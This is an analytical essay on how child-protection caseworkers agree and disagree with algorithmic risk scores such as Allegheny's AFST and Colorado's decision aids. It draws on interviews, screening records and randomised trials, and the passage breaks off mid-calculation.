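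In State A, caseworkers had to assign the highest risk category to the most severe cases whatever the points, for instance if a parent had severely injured the child or a sibling had died from the parent's abuse or neglect. They could also raise the risk level in other cases with a supervisor's approval, but they could never lower it. Almost all the complaints Bosk reports are about totals that were too high, partly because a caseworker who thought a total was too low could seek approval to raise the risk level. We therefore can't learn from the interviews how State A's caseworkers would have reacted to low scores for severe cases if they had had no power to raise them.

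A family's total could rise without anyone doing anything dangerous. Families got points for having several children, for having a young child, for earlier reports (whether or not the agency had confirmed them) and for a parent having been abused as a child. Domestic violence came up in two places on the form. One investigator visited a home after a report that the children lacked food and clothing and found plenty of both. The family's risk level still "scored through the roof" because of past domestic violence, past substance abuse and, the investigator thought, the father's childhood. She found no maltreatment and closed the case, but if she had confirmed even a minor problem, she couldn't have lowered the risk level.

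Caseworkers estimated that about half of the cases in which they found no maltreatment scored as high risk. Bosk thinks this casts serious doubt on the tool. The figure is weak evidence, because it comes from memory and caseworkers didn't have to complete the form in those cases. The form also estimates the chance of future maltreatment, so a high score can be right even if the latest report was false. For example, a family that has been reported many times may be at higher risk even if the newest report came from a spiteful neighbour.

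Some objections were about fairness. Casey, a caseworker, described a mother of three who had mental health problems and a violent partner. The mother welcomed help, went to counselling and wanted a home of her own, but her risk score required the agency to go to court. Casey said of another case that a parent should count as a risk because of what she had decided and done, "not because of the things that happened to her." Casey's objection would stand even if such events predicted maltreatment, because it concerns what the state may hold against a parent.

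Some caseworkers changed their answers on the form until the result matched what they already wanted to do. Bosk also cites a study from Illinois in which caseworkers inflated risk scores to obtain services for families. Where this happens, recorded agreement between the caseworker and the score is very weak evidence that they would have agreed if the answers had not been changed.

### Too tight and too loose

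In *The Goldilocks Problem* (2017), Bosk then compared State A with a second state, State B, where caseworkers had to complete the same assessment but the policy didn't explain how to use the result. About two-thirds of the 35 caseworkers in State A were dissatisfied with the strict policy, and a third ignored it entirely. In State B, most of the 31 caseworkers said the tool had little or no effect on their decisions.

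*The goldilocks problem* (Bosk and Feely, 2020) argues that these differences came from the tool and from state policy, not from individual caseworkers. The developers intended agencies to combine the assessment with professional judgement but gave hardly any guidance on how. In *Too Hot or Too Cold?*, a UConn Today article about the study, Megan Feely explains that the assessment is "a hard number" rather than another piece of descriptive information for a caseworker to weigh.

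Suppose a family scores 19 and the caseworker knows that the father has left. The caseworker should lower the estimate a good deal if his record accounts for most of the score, but hardly at all if it accounts for very little or if the model already allows for his absence. The caseworker can't tell which is true from the score alone, and so must either accept it whole or set it aside. State A's policy pushed people towards accepting the score, and State B's towards setting it aside. Douglas County, where teams were free to disregard the DCDA, ended up much like State B.

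### Ratings and notes from the same hand

*How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) shows how much of a caseworker's account can be missing from a risk rating, even without a predictive model. The study used data on 2,000 Washington State cases from the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM), a form on which caseworkers rate risk from 0 to 5. An earlier project had also coded caseworkers' notes on the same families. The researchers looked for cases in which the notes described a particular risk but the form was marked "no risk."

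That happened in 31.5% of the cases whose notes described an unsafe home, 27.2% of those with economic hardship and 22.6% of those where the family lacked basic resources. The rate was 9.5% for medical evidence of physical injury and 3.7% for medical evidence of medical neglect. The largest gaps were in housing and poverty, whereas injuries should have had the largest if caseworkers' knowledge were most likely to get lost in extreme cases. Medical evidence of sexual abuse is an exception, at 25%. Some of these rates may rest on very few cases, since 9.5% could be 2 of 21 and 3.7% could be 1 of 27.

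The same caseworker filled in the form and wrote the notes, so the mismatches aren't errors by an algorithm, and both accounts may be right. Saxena and colleagues explain that a caseworker may rate the risk as high because sexual abuse took place, then write in the notes that the child is no longer in danger because a parent has acted to protect them. The form and the notes can also describe different days. Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023) later analysed notes from an agency in the Midwest in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*. They found that risks and protections kept changing during a case, so no single estimate could describe it fully. They also warn that the notes contain caseworkers' own biases.

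The Washington ratings may reflect such a bias. When the researchers modelled the overall risk rating, the strongest predictor was how well the parent cooperated with the agency. Each step towards worse cooperation multiplied the odds of a higher-risk classification by about 1.5. The researchers list 12 significant predictors, none of which measures how badly the child was hurt. This suggests that something other than severity can dominate a caseworker's judgement, and that a parent who argues with the agency may look more dangerous than one who doesn't. It doesn't show that caseworkers were indifferent to injuries, since the overall rating was about the risk of further harm.

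### Blame, autonomy and unexplained numbers

Besides missing facts, blame after a child's death explains some of the resistance, though it seems to act mainly through the rules that agencies write. Bosk links State A's ban on lowering scores to the public anger that follows such deaths, while the damage from an unnecessary removal goes largely unseen. Rare deaths can therefore cause disagreement indirectly, when an agency that fears another one adopts rules that push scores upwards and caseworkers object to the results for ordinary families. This is probably the best argument that outliers contribute to the disagreement, and it holds even if the model handles severe cases well.

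In Allegheny, managers' attention also pushed staff towards following high scores. Some had attended or heard about monthly meetings at which analysts discussed how often supervisors overrode the high-risk rule. "You don't want to be accused of not using the tool," one staff member said. Some admitted to screening in referrals against their own judgement. But investigators' workload gave staff a reason to override high scores. One screener estimated that following the AFST every time would require at least 50% more caseworkers, and a supervisor screened out a referral with a score of 13 partly to avoid adding to investigators' work. Some overrides may therefore reflect a staff shortage more than an opinion about the family.

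Professional autonomy is harder to separate from experience. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers' decisions were closer to the scores than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool was introduced. Senior workers were also far more likely to screen referrals in, even after the researchers allowed for the score and other features of the case. They may have been defending their independence, or they may have learned to recognise dangers that the score misses. Their caution also fits the idea that people become wary after years of seeing bad outcomes, but the study didn't test whether their extra investigations found more children in danger.

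In Allegheny, the county's response to criticism seems to have discouraged staff from challenging scores. Staff could also use their written reasons for overriding the high-risk rule to report a faulty score. Some said the replies only explained why the score was right, and several had given up sending comments. They thought they overrode the rule less often than before because they had stopped expecting to change anything.

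Caseworkers in both counties knew little about how the scores worked. Douglas County gave its teams three hours of training, and some caseworkers admitted they hadn't read the materials. Allegheny published detailed reports about the AFST but deliberately told its staff little, for fear that they would adjust the information they entered to get the score they wanted. The staff experimented instead, betting on what a score would be or running the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed.

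This taught them a good deal, but some of it was wrong. Several believed that larger families always scored higher, when the number of children had a negative weight. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 without apparent change in the information. A screener compared relying on the tool to "religious faith." Such experiences can make people distrust every score, even for ordinary families. Several staff said they would use the AFST better if they understood it.

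Eiermann and colleagues found that caseworkers in Douglas County did not resist the DCDA on principle. They opened it when the protocol required it, accepted that extreme scores meant something, and didn't treat the tool as a threat to their authority. The researchers suggest that this may be because the tool was new, or because caseworkers have shorter careers and less institutional power than the judges who have resisted similar scores in the criminal courts. Caseworkers may also have found the score easy to tolerate because they were free to disregard it. In Allegheny, high scores came with default decisions, and managers counted the overrides. One screener there told Kawakami and colleagues, "I hate it," and thought the tool should have no role at all.

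## What screening records show about overrides

Recorded meetings and interviews show why caseworkers go against a score, but not how often they do. Screening records can show how often, because agencies log every decision and researchers can calculate the score an old referral would have had. In Allegheny County, the decision did not match the score for roughly a third of children. In more than half of those mismatches, the county did not investigate a high-scoring child. Severe cases can probably account for only a few per cent of the mismatches. It is much harder to tell from the records whether the decision or the score was right.

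### Disagreement before anyone saw a score

According to Hurley, before Allegheny County had a risk model, its screeners were already screening out 27% of the families the model would have rated highest-risk and screening in 48% of those it would have rated lowest-risk.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared 12,680 referrals from the 19 months before the AFST with 10,946 from the 17 months after it. They left out referrals the county had to investigate by law. Before the launch, staff screened in 65% of the referrals with scores high enough to trigger the mandatory screen-in alert and 61% of the rest. Afterwards the rates were 77% and 49%.

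The disagreement was therefore greater when nobody had seen a score. This weakens the claim that missed deaths led caseworkers to distrust the tool. Distrust may sustain some of the disagreement, but it can't have started it, because caseworkers disagreed before there was a score to distrust.

Most of the change came from the alert. In a regression that controlled for the type of allegation, the month and the screener, the alert roughly tripled the odds of an investigation. The effect of each extra point on the scale stayed about the same. A general trend probably doesn't explain the change, because screening followed almost the same pattern in 2015 and in the first seven months of 2016.

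### A third of decisions

Strictly speaking, an override is a decision against a recommendation or default, and most scores come with neither. Researchers therefore have to choose a cut-off to calculate an overall rate of disagreement. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) imagined a policy under which the county would investigate every referral scoring 15 or more and no others. They chose 15 because the screen labelled scores from 15 to 20 as high risk, and because the policy would have produced about as many investigations as the county carried out. They compared the policy with the county's decisions between August 2016 and May 2018, using 51,750 records, one for each child on each referral.

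| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 15 or more, but screened out | 22.3% | 17.6% |
| Score of 14 or less, but screened in | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| All disagreements | 35.4% | 37.1% |

Across both groups, staff decisions differed from the score for 36% of children. Staff screened out 20% of all children despite high scores and screened in 16% despite lower scores. The paper's text gives 29.5% where the table has 19.5%, but only the lower figure fits the paper's totals.

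A different cut-off would give a different rate, and some of these disagreements are slight. Cheng and colleagues watched a caseworker handle a report about a mother of four that scored 11. The caseworker recommended an investigation because the referral combined alleged drug use, young children, an earlier truancy report and worrying dental problems, and would have screened it out with only one or two of these. The researchers' cut-off makes this a disagreement, although a score of 11 carried no recommendation.

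True overrides were less common. About 29% of children had a placement score high enough to trigger the mandatory screen-in alert, and supervisors screened out 21% of those, or 6% of all children. Fogliato and colleagues' figures imply a similar rate, 23% of referrals. Both rates are well below the earlier figure of more than a third, perhaps because the sources cover different periods and count cases differently.

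### The most that severe cases could explain

Suppose that 1% of the referrals that reach a screener are egregious, and that staff go against the score on every one of them. If they disagree with the score on a third of all referrals, the egregious ones make up

0.01 ÷ 0.333 = 3%

of the disagreements. This is a ceiling. Many severe cases have high scores, and on those the staff and the score would agree. For egregious cases to make up even half of the disagreements, they would have to be at least one referral in six.

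The county's records offer a rough check on the assumed 1%. In the data that Rittenhouse and colleagues analysed, 0.4% of GPS referrals had an allegation categorised as "causing death of child", and 3.5% had one categorised as "imminent risk". The ceiling would rise to about 11% if all the imminent-risk referrals were counted as egregious, and to 27% if every GPS referral that alleged physical maltreatment were counted, including the slaps.

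This calculation excludes many of the most serious reports, because the county must investigate abuse reports whatever their score. Abuse reports made up 15% of the 93,650 referrals in the same data. A few abuse allegations appear in GPS referrals, probably because someone added them after the state had classified the report.

The direction of the disagreements also counts against the outlier explanation, as it did in the recorded complaints. In 56% of the disagreements in Cheng and colleagues' data, the score was high but the caseworker didn't think an investigation was needed.

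Such overrides may have nothing to do with severity. Suppose a teenager with a score of 20 is nearly 18. An investigation can take 60 days, and the teenager may be an adult by the end of it, so a supervisor might reasonably screen out the referral even if the family's history is as bad as the score implies. The county seems to have accepted this reasoning, because Version 2's high-risk protocol applies only if a child on the referral is 16 or younger.

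Cheng and colleagues observed a real case of the same kind. A judge had ordered the agency to look into the family of a child who was in juvenile custody. The family had several earlier referrals and had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times, and the score was 20. The caseworker wanted to screen the referral out because the child was already locked up. The model could not account for where the child was living, but nothing in the case suggests that the score misrepresented the family's history.

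### When the software showed the wrong score

For more than a year after the launch, a software fault caused the AFST to show some wrong scores. Some queries of a family's records wrongly returned zero, so a parent with several jail terms could appear to have none. Most of the scores shown were still correct or nearly so. The county later recalculated the scores, which allowed Fogliato and colleagues to compare those staff saw with the correct ones.

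Staff did not simply follow incorrect scores. When the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high as for correctly displayed referrals with the same recalculated score. These investigations were also more useful, with 2.8 times the odds of leading to services for the family or to a reopened case. Referrals that should have triggered the mandatory alert but didn't were as likely to be investigated as those that did trigger it.

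This is probably because screeners could still see the family's history in the county's data warehouse. A screener who saw a score of 9 next to a long list of earlier referrals would have had good reason to trust the list. Many of the staff had also learned the job before the tool existed and knew how to read the records without it. These overrides resemble Meehl's broken leg, except that the facts missing from the score were the ordinary contents of a family's file, so a screener could notice they were missing even when the family wasn't an outlier.

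Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the scoring errors from other features of a case, which weakens the comparison. Families whose scores were too low may therefore have been in more danger than their recalculated scores suggest. If so, staff may have been responding to that danger without noticing anything wrong with the score.

Staff may have been worse at resisting false alarms. In 41 referrals, the fault produced a mandatory alert that should not have appeared. Staff seemed more likely to screen these in than similar referrals, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to anything, though 41 cases are too few to be sure. If the pattern is real, requiring a supervisor's approval to overturn a default screen-in can push staff into needless investigations in a way that showing them a score does not.

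### Who was right

Cheng and colleagues also tried to measure accuracy. They counted a decision to screen in as correct if the child was removed from home within two years or reported again within two months, and a decision to screen out as correct if neither happened. By this standard, the imagined policy made the correct decision for 51.0% of children and the staff did so for 46.5%. Both figures are low partly because most investigated children are neither removed nor quickly reported again, so most decisions to screen in count as mistakes.

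In April 2022 the county sent the researchers a corrected dataset, which identified individual children better and used different rules about which referrals to leave out. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated their analysis on the remaining 35,697 records, and the earlier result did not hold. The staff were right about 50.4% of children and the imagined policy about 48.4%. The researchers no longer think their data can show which is more accurate.

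The formula for comparing a person with a statistical rule, d(2q − 1), shows how little the two versions differ. With disagreement on 36% of children, a deficit of 4.5 percentage points means that staff were right in

q = ½ × (1 − 0.045 ÷ 0.36) = 44%

of the disagreements. If the rate of disagreement was the same in the corrected data, an advantage of 2 points means they were right in 53%. So by this measure neither the staff nor the score won clearly, and a change in the data was enough to reverse the order.

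A deeper problem with any such measure is that it depends on outcomes that the decision itself affects. Suppose the county screens out 100 children with high scores, and 40 of them would have gone into placement if it had investigated. These children can now enter placement only if someone reports the family again and the county investigates. If this happens to half of the 40, the records show 20 placements, and the staff appear to have been right about 80 children instead of 60. The records can also make the score look more accurate than it is, because when staff follow a high score, the investigation they start makes the predicted placement more likely.

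Comparing the whole system before and after the launch avoids some of these difficulties, because it does not require estimating what a hypothetical policy would have done. The county commissioned an outside evaluation of this kind from Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, who reported in 2019. According to Cheng and colleagues, accuracy rose for children the county screened in and may have fallen slightly for children it screened out. The overall screen-in rate did not fall. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that the evaluation followed cases for only 17 months and had limited power to detect effects.

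Fogliato and colleagues found signs that investigations had become better targeted. The share that led to services for the family rose from 14% to 17%, and the share that reopened a closed case rose from 11% to 16%.

Rittenhouse and colleagues used data from a longer period, 2010 to September 2019. They counted a referral as a false negative if the county screened it out and a child went into placement within six months. They defined false positives in two ways, as investigations without a placement within six months and as investigations that confirmed no allegation. The table gives each measure as a share of all GPS referrals for the group.

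| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, then a placement | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Screened in, no placement | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Screened in, nothing confirmed | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Every rate fell, and a general change in reporting or removals is unlikely to explain the improvement, because false positives rose over the same period among the abuse reports that the county must always investigate.

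The fall in false negatives came entirely from referrals with scores of 18 to 20. This would be expected if staff had previously been too ready to dismiss high scores. It would also happen if the county simply investigated more of these families, and under the first definition false positives in this band rose. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that the benefits probably outweigh the harm from the extra investigations, partly because a family may receive useful services even if no child is removed. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan have a stake in that conclusion, since they built the AFST, still work with the county and have interests in a data consultancy.

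For referrals with scores of 17 or less, the false negative rate was about the same before and after the launch. One worry behind the outlier explanation is that staff will ignore a child in serious danger because the score is low. These figures show no sign of that, but they track placement within six months, a much broader outcome than death or near-fatal injury. A rise in such rare outcomes would not show up in them.

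### Racial gaps

Black children are more likely than white children to be the subject of an investigation, and the same records show how scores and overrides affect the difference. The table gives the Black-white gap in screen-in rates, in percentage points, from four analyses of Allegheny's discretionary referrals.

| Analysis | Before the AFST | With the AFST | If scores alone decided |
|---|---|---|---|
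| Fogliato and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Stapleton and colleagues | 8 | 7 | 18 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 11 | 8 | Not estimated |

The last column is hypothetical. County leaders have said that the AFST never makes the decision alone, so Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the comparison as purely theoretical. Their objection is fair if the column is used to describe what the county does. But the column is still useful for working out what overrides achieve, because it differs from the one before it only where staff departed from the score.

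A few extreme cases could not have produced a difference that large. If staff went against the score for only 1% of children in each group, and every one of those decisions screened out a Black child or screened in a white child, the gap would shrink by just 2 points. In Cheng and colleagues' data it shrank by 11. The disagreements must therefore be spread across many ordinary referrals, which is consistent with the 3% ceiling.

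Staff narrowed the gap by giving weight to things other than the score, not by treating scores differently according to race. Fogliato and colleagues found that a higher score raised the chance of an investigation by about as much for Black children as for others. Several staff told Cheng and colleagues that the AFST scores families with long records in public systems too high, and in Pittsburgh those families are more often Black. Some also said they allowed for reporters who are quicker to report a Black family.

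The analyses disagree about whether the AFST itself reduced the racial gap in screening. Fogliato and colleagues found no change, while Rittenhouse and colleagues found a fall of 3.3 points, or 3.1 after adjusting for the score and other features of the referral. The evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also found a narrower gap in screening, but possibly a wider one in accuracy. Differences in the data probably explain some of the disagreement. When Stapleton and colleagues switched to the county's corrected records, an apparent rise of about 10 points in the overall screen-in rate disappeared, and a 3-point change in a racial gap could easily depend on similar choices. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* attributes the racial gap in screening partly to the software fault, because exposure to the wrong scores was associated with race.

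The strongest evidence that the tool made a difference comes from the highest-risk referrals, those with scores of 18 to 20. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the racial gap in this group was 9.2 points before the launch and fell by 6.0 points afterwards. That reduction lasted, although the gap across all referrals later began to widen again. Staff seem to have been more willing to leave high-risk white families uninvestigated than high-risk Black families, and a default in favour of investigating seems to have narrowed the difference. Before the launch, a few of the 29 screeners studied also had very large racial gaps in their decisions. Afterwards, the gaps varied much less from screener to screener.

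Removals followed a similar pattern. Before the AFST, a referral involving a Black child was 3.7 percentage points more likely to lead to a removal within three months, and the launch cut the difference by about half. When the researchers used abuse reports as a comparison group, they got almost the same estimate, 1.7 points, but it was significant only at the 10% level.

Grimon and Mills's randomised trial, *Better Together?* (2025), also found a smaller racial gap in investigations when workers could see the scores, in this case among children with low scores. So there is reasonable evidence that scores can reduce unequal treatment, even though following them automatically would probably have widened the gap in Allegheny.

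### A county where only the morning teams had scores

The most striking evidence of disagreement outside Allegheny comes from a large county in the western United States. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a scoring tool that the county introduced in December 2021. Like the DCDA, it predicts placement within two years and does not use the current allegation. Teams of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers met in the morning and the afternoon, but only the morning teams could see a score because of a limitation in the county's computer system. The researchers used this unplanned difference to estimate the tool's effect.

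Their simplest regression with risk categories implies the following screen-in rates.

| Risk category | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 54% | 53% |
| Low | 58% | 44% |
| Medium | 65% | 50% |
| High | 42% | 41% |
| Very high | 38% | 40% |

Teams that worked without the tool were less likely to investigate a family in the very high category than one in the very low category. Their decisions conflicted with the model's ranking across much of the scale, so the disagreement was not limited to a few unusual cases.

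The county's rules for sending referrals to a team may explain part of this. A referral qualifies if, for example, the family has had two others screened out in the past year, or if an adult in the home has a conviction for a violent crime. Families with long histories can therefore reach a team with only a minor allegation, while a family with no history needs some other reason. The high-scoring referrals in this sample would then tend to involve less serious allegations, and a team that judged each referral by its allegation would screen more of them out. In that case the disagreement would arise, as in Allegheny, because the score and the team's decision were based on different things.

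Access to scores led teams to investigate fewer families in the low and medium categories but made no clear difference for families with high scores. The effects faded over time, even though teams consulted the tool more often. Unlike Allegheny, this county set no default response to a high score. This contrast is consistent with the evidence that Allegheny's alert changed more decisions than the score did, but the counties differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

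The study provides only weak evidence. The researchers couldn't tell morning from afternoon meetings before the launch because the timestamps were unreliable, so they couldn't check whether morning and afternoon decisions had always differed. The direction of the overall effect also varies within the paper. Morning teams screened in 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, yet the basic regression associates use of the tool with a screen-in rate about 6 points lower. The ranking of risk categories without the tool is more reliable, because it holds when the researchers control for the supervisor, the date, the type of allegation and the reporter.

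### Scores during investigations

Some agencies use a score only after opening an investigation. Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, compared more than a million investigations in 121 counties across eight states, before and after each county adopted such a tool. In 116 of the counties, the tool was Rapid Safety Feedback, which Illinois abandoned. It flags a child when the predicted risk of another confirmed case of maltreatment within 12 months is above 50%. The caseworker and a supervisor then usually review the case more closely.

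After adoption, the share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment fell by 0.8 percentage points, from about one in five. It fell by 0.8 points for Black children and 1.2 points for Hispanic children, with no clear change for white children. But among the 10% of children at highest risk, confirmations rose by 2.1 points. Caseworkers in these counties therefore seem to have responded to high scores, much as supervisors in Allegheny did when a score came with a rule.

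The records don't show which caseworkers overrode a flag. The companies that sell these tools don't release their scores, so Eiermann estimated each child's risk with a separate model. Some children in the top tenth may therefore never have had a flag. A confirmed finding is also the agency's own decision. More confirmed findings among high-risk children could mean that caseworkers uncovered maltreatment they would otherwise have missed, or that a flag made them more willing to confirm a doubtful allegation.

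Eiermann found that the share of children with another confirmed case in the following year rose by 1.3 points, although one might expect it to fall if the extra attention had protected them. A check using false dates for the tools' adoption suggests caution about attributing the increase to the tools. The effects also varied by county, and neither population, poverty nor the number of investigations explained why. Eiermann leaves open the possibility that caseworkers in different offices use the same scores differently.

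## What randomised trials show

Unlike screening records, a randomised trial can show how children would have fared on average if teams had decided without the score, because researchers choose at random which teams see one. Researchers have run at least three such trials in child protection. In one that used hospital records, children had fewer hospital visits for injuries when teams could see a score, although the teams investigated no more families and didn't prioritise those with high scores.

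The last step of the outlier explanation is that a tool fails on the worst cases because the model handles them badly. That doesn't follow if a score can improve decisions about those cases without predicting them.

### Two trials in Colorado

Two of the trials are easy to confuse because both took place in Colorado and tested tools from the same Auckland developers. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman evaluated the Douglas County Decision Aid (DCDA) in *Algorithms and Decision-Making* (2025). Douglas County introduced the tool as a year-long trial in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Grimon and Mills ran the trial reported in *Better Together?* from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties. They don't name the county, but they describe the Douglas County trial as the work of a different agency.

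| | Fitzpatrick and colleagues | Grimon and Mills |
|---|---|---|
| What chance decided | Whether a team had the score on a given day | Whether teams had the score for a given household, then and at any later referral |
| When teams saw the score | After a preliminary decision | After hearing the allegation, before deciding |
| Later outcomes checked | New referrals, placements | New referrals, placements, hospital visits |
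| Main result | Slightly shorter discussions, some change in investigation rates | Fewer hospital visits linked to harm, no change in the investigation rate |

About 170 workers took part in the trial by Grimon and Mills, usually in teams of about five. One worker read the allegation aloud, then someone, usually the supervisor, opened the tool. It showed each child's score, from 1 to 20, for some households and no scores for the others. The team then talked until everyone agreed. Like the DCDA, the model predicted placement mainly from the family's earlier contact with child protection, not from the current allegation. No score came with a default decision. Teams recorded the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

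The analysis covers 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Siblings shared a group, so the trial has about 2,800 independent units, not 4,681.

A coding error in the random assignment overwrote some children's groups, and the researchers left out the 238 children affected. The attempted correction assigned siblings with no listed mother individually, but gave the whole family access if any sibling was assigned to it, so three such siblings had only a 1 in 8 chance of ending up in the control group. The analysis accounts for this, and the two groups had similar histories before the trial, so these faults probably matter little.

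### Fewer hospital visits

Grimon and Mills counted visits to any hospital in the state, starting 30 days after the first referral. The delay excluded check-ups that an investigation might prompt. The table shows the six kinds of visit they examined. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect.

| Kind of visit | Visits per 100 children without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
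|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 54.3 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance use or exposure | 7.9 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six measures of harm fell, but none of the individual declines was statistically significant at the 5% level. For injuries, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% fewer visits to 2% more. An index combining all six measures fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

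The estimate for injuries has also shrunk from draft to draft. It was 32% in the abstract in the American Economic Association's conference programme, *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024). The January 2025 version of *Better Together?* put it at 29%, and the February 2026 version put it at 21%. Because the estimate has changed this much between drafts, it is less certain than its p-value suggests.

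With the tool, a child was 60% less likely to be among the 1% of children with the highest values on the harm index (p = 0.004). That is roughly 16 children with the tool and 31 without it, even though the control group was smaller. The top 1% included more than half of the children whom doctors had diagnosed as maltreated, so the tool seems to have helped with some of the worst cases.

This is encouraging, but Grimon and Mills did not preregister the comparison. Children are also usually in the top 1% because of many visits rather than one grave injury. The median child in the group had a high-priority visit every three months, which severe asthma could cause.

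The average of the index has an outlier problem of its own, in the sense of extreme outcomes. The most extreme child was 29 standard deviations above the mean. If that child was one of the 2,098 in the control group, the child alone raised the group's average by

29 / 2,098 = 0.014 standard deviations,

which is more than a quarter of the tool's whole estimated effect. The comparison of the top 1% avoids this problem because each child counts once, however extreme. The researchers also reshuffled the groups at random many times, and an effect as large as the real one appeared only about 4% of the time. A benefit is therefore more likely than not, but its size is very uncertain.

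### The same number of investigations

Teams screened in about 30% of children whether or not they had the tool. Either way, they were not much more likely to investigate a child with a high score than one with a low score. In an early draft, Grimon and Mills reported that access to the tool shifted investigations towards low-scoring children, but that pattern disappeared once they removed 544 children whose referrals went to overflow teams that didn't use the tool.

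Their explanation for the benefit is that the score freed the teams' attention. Without it, workers have to piece together a family's history from the records during the meeting. The score condenses much of that history into one number, so workers can think harder about what the number leaves out, such as who has custody, how the other children are doing and what has changed since the last report. This helps them judge which children are in danger now and investigate those children instead of others, which prevents some of the harm.

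The teams' notes give some support to the first part of this account. With the tool, the share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose from 59% to 63%, and the share with words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", rose from 65% to 69%. Both changes are small, and the researchers chose the words to fit their ideas about what the tool might do. When they used software to sort the notes into 131 topics and predict from these whether a team had the tool, the AUC was about 55%, barely better than chance. Discussions lasted about 20 minutes and were about a minute shorter with the tool, a difference within the margin of error.

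The evidence is better that the teams chose different children when they had the tool. Children they screened out with the tool later had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower than those they screened out without it. The agency didn't investigate either group, so the difference probably reflects which children the teams screened out, though it is significant only at the 10% level. Among children the teams screened in, investigators found an injury in about 11% of cases with the tool and 6% without it. This finding is valuable because it comes from the agency's own records, not from hospitals, and because investigators didn't normally see the score.

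If the tool works by freeing attention, it should help most in complicated referrals, where there is more to think about. The reduction in harm did occur almost entirely in these referrals, whether the researchers defined them by signs of uncertainty in the notes, discussions of 15 minutes or more, or a recent hospital visit.

Grimon and Mills can't rule out a simpler explanation, that seeing any number on the screen would have led teams to consider the family's history. They found no benefit in the 11% of cases where a team with access tried to see the score but couldn't, but the 95% interval for those cases runs from a fall of 0.06 standard deviations to a rise of 0.10, so it includes a benefit as large as the main result.

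A rough calculation suggests that the true effect on injuries is smaller than 21%. Suppose that 10 children in every 100 would be injured without an investigation, that an investigation prevents half of such injuries, and that teams investigate 30 children. If they choose no better than chance, they investigate 3 of the 10 and prevent 1.5 injuries, leaving 8.5. A fall of 21% would bring this down to 6.7, so the teams would have to investigate six or seven of the 10 while still investigating only 30 children in total. Even if an investigation always prevented the injury, they would have to investigate four or five of the 10. That is a large improvement to expect from such small changes in discussion, especially as many childhood injuries are ordinary accidents that no investigation would prevent.

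### Choosing among the high scores

The benefit seems to have been greatest for the fifth of children with the highest scores, although teams did not investigate more of them when they had the tool. Among children who scored 20 and whom teams screened out, the later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average without the tool, compared with about 0.1 with it. This difference is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

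If this result is real, it fits Berger's image of a pile of needles. The score identified a group of children, and the teams, who had facts the model lacked, seem to have chosen better within that group. Grimon and Mills estimate that requiring an investigation for every very high score would have added little, because few badly harmed children remained among those screened out.

There are also good reasons not to investigate every high-scoring child. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already been through an investigation in the previous year, and another investigation might have added little. State law also rules out an investigation if the allegation doesn't amount to abuse or neglect, however long the family's history, and requires one if there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history.

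The evidence on race is much weaker. Only 170 of the children were recorded as Black. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 43 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child in the main regression. The paper's text gives this gap as 60 points. With the tool, the gap in the regression was 2 points. For above-median scores, the gap was about 11 points both with and without the tool.

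Some of these comparisons rest on as few as 23 Black children, and the agency had no record of race for 29% of the sample. The test that Grimon and Mills registered in advance, which uses the full scale from 1 to 20, showed no significant change. The tool also had no clear effect on the difference in harm between Black children and others. The trial is consistent with the narrower gaps found in some of Allegheny's records, but adds little evidence for them.

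### Why Douglas County found less

Fitzpatrick and colleagues set out to learn whether access to the DCDA changed investigations, decision times, later referrals and placements, according to their abstract in the American Economic Association programme. Grimon and Mills summarise the results as a small reduction in discussion time and some change in investigation rates. Wildeman, who worked on the trial, and his co-authors on the study of the trial's recorded meetings call the tool's effects "unexpectedly modest".

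The two Colorado trials conflict less than this suggests, because the main benefit Grimon and Mills report is in hospital visits, which weren't among the outcomes listed for Douglas County. Grimon and Mills also found little effect on the outcomes that both trials checked. New referrals fell by 5% and removals rose slightly, both well within the margin of error. Referrals are a noisy measure in any case. Referrals from the police, which investigators confirm relatively often, fell by 12.5%, while those from teachers and other education staff rose by 7.6%, but neither change was significant.

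The Douglas County trial was also less able to detect effects on children. COVID disrupted it, and chance assigned the score to teams on particular days instead of to families. Suppose half of the meetings had the score. A family referred three times would then have a probability of only

0.5³ = 0.125

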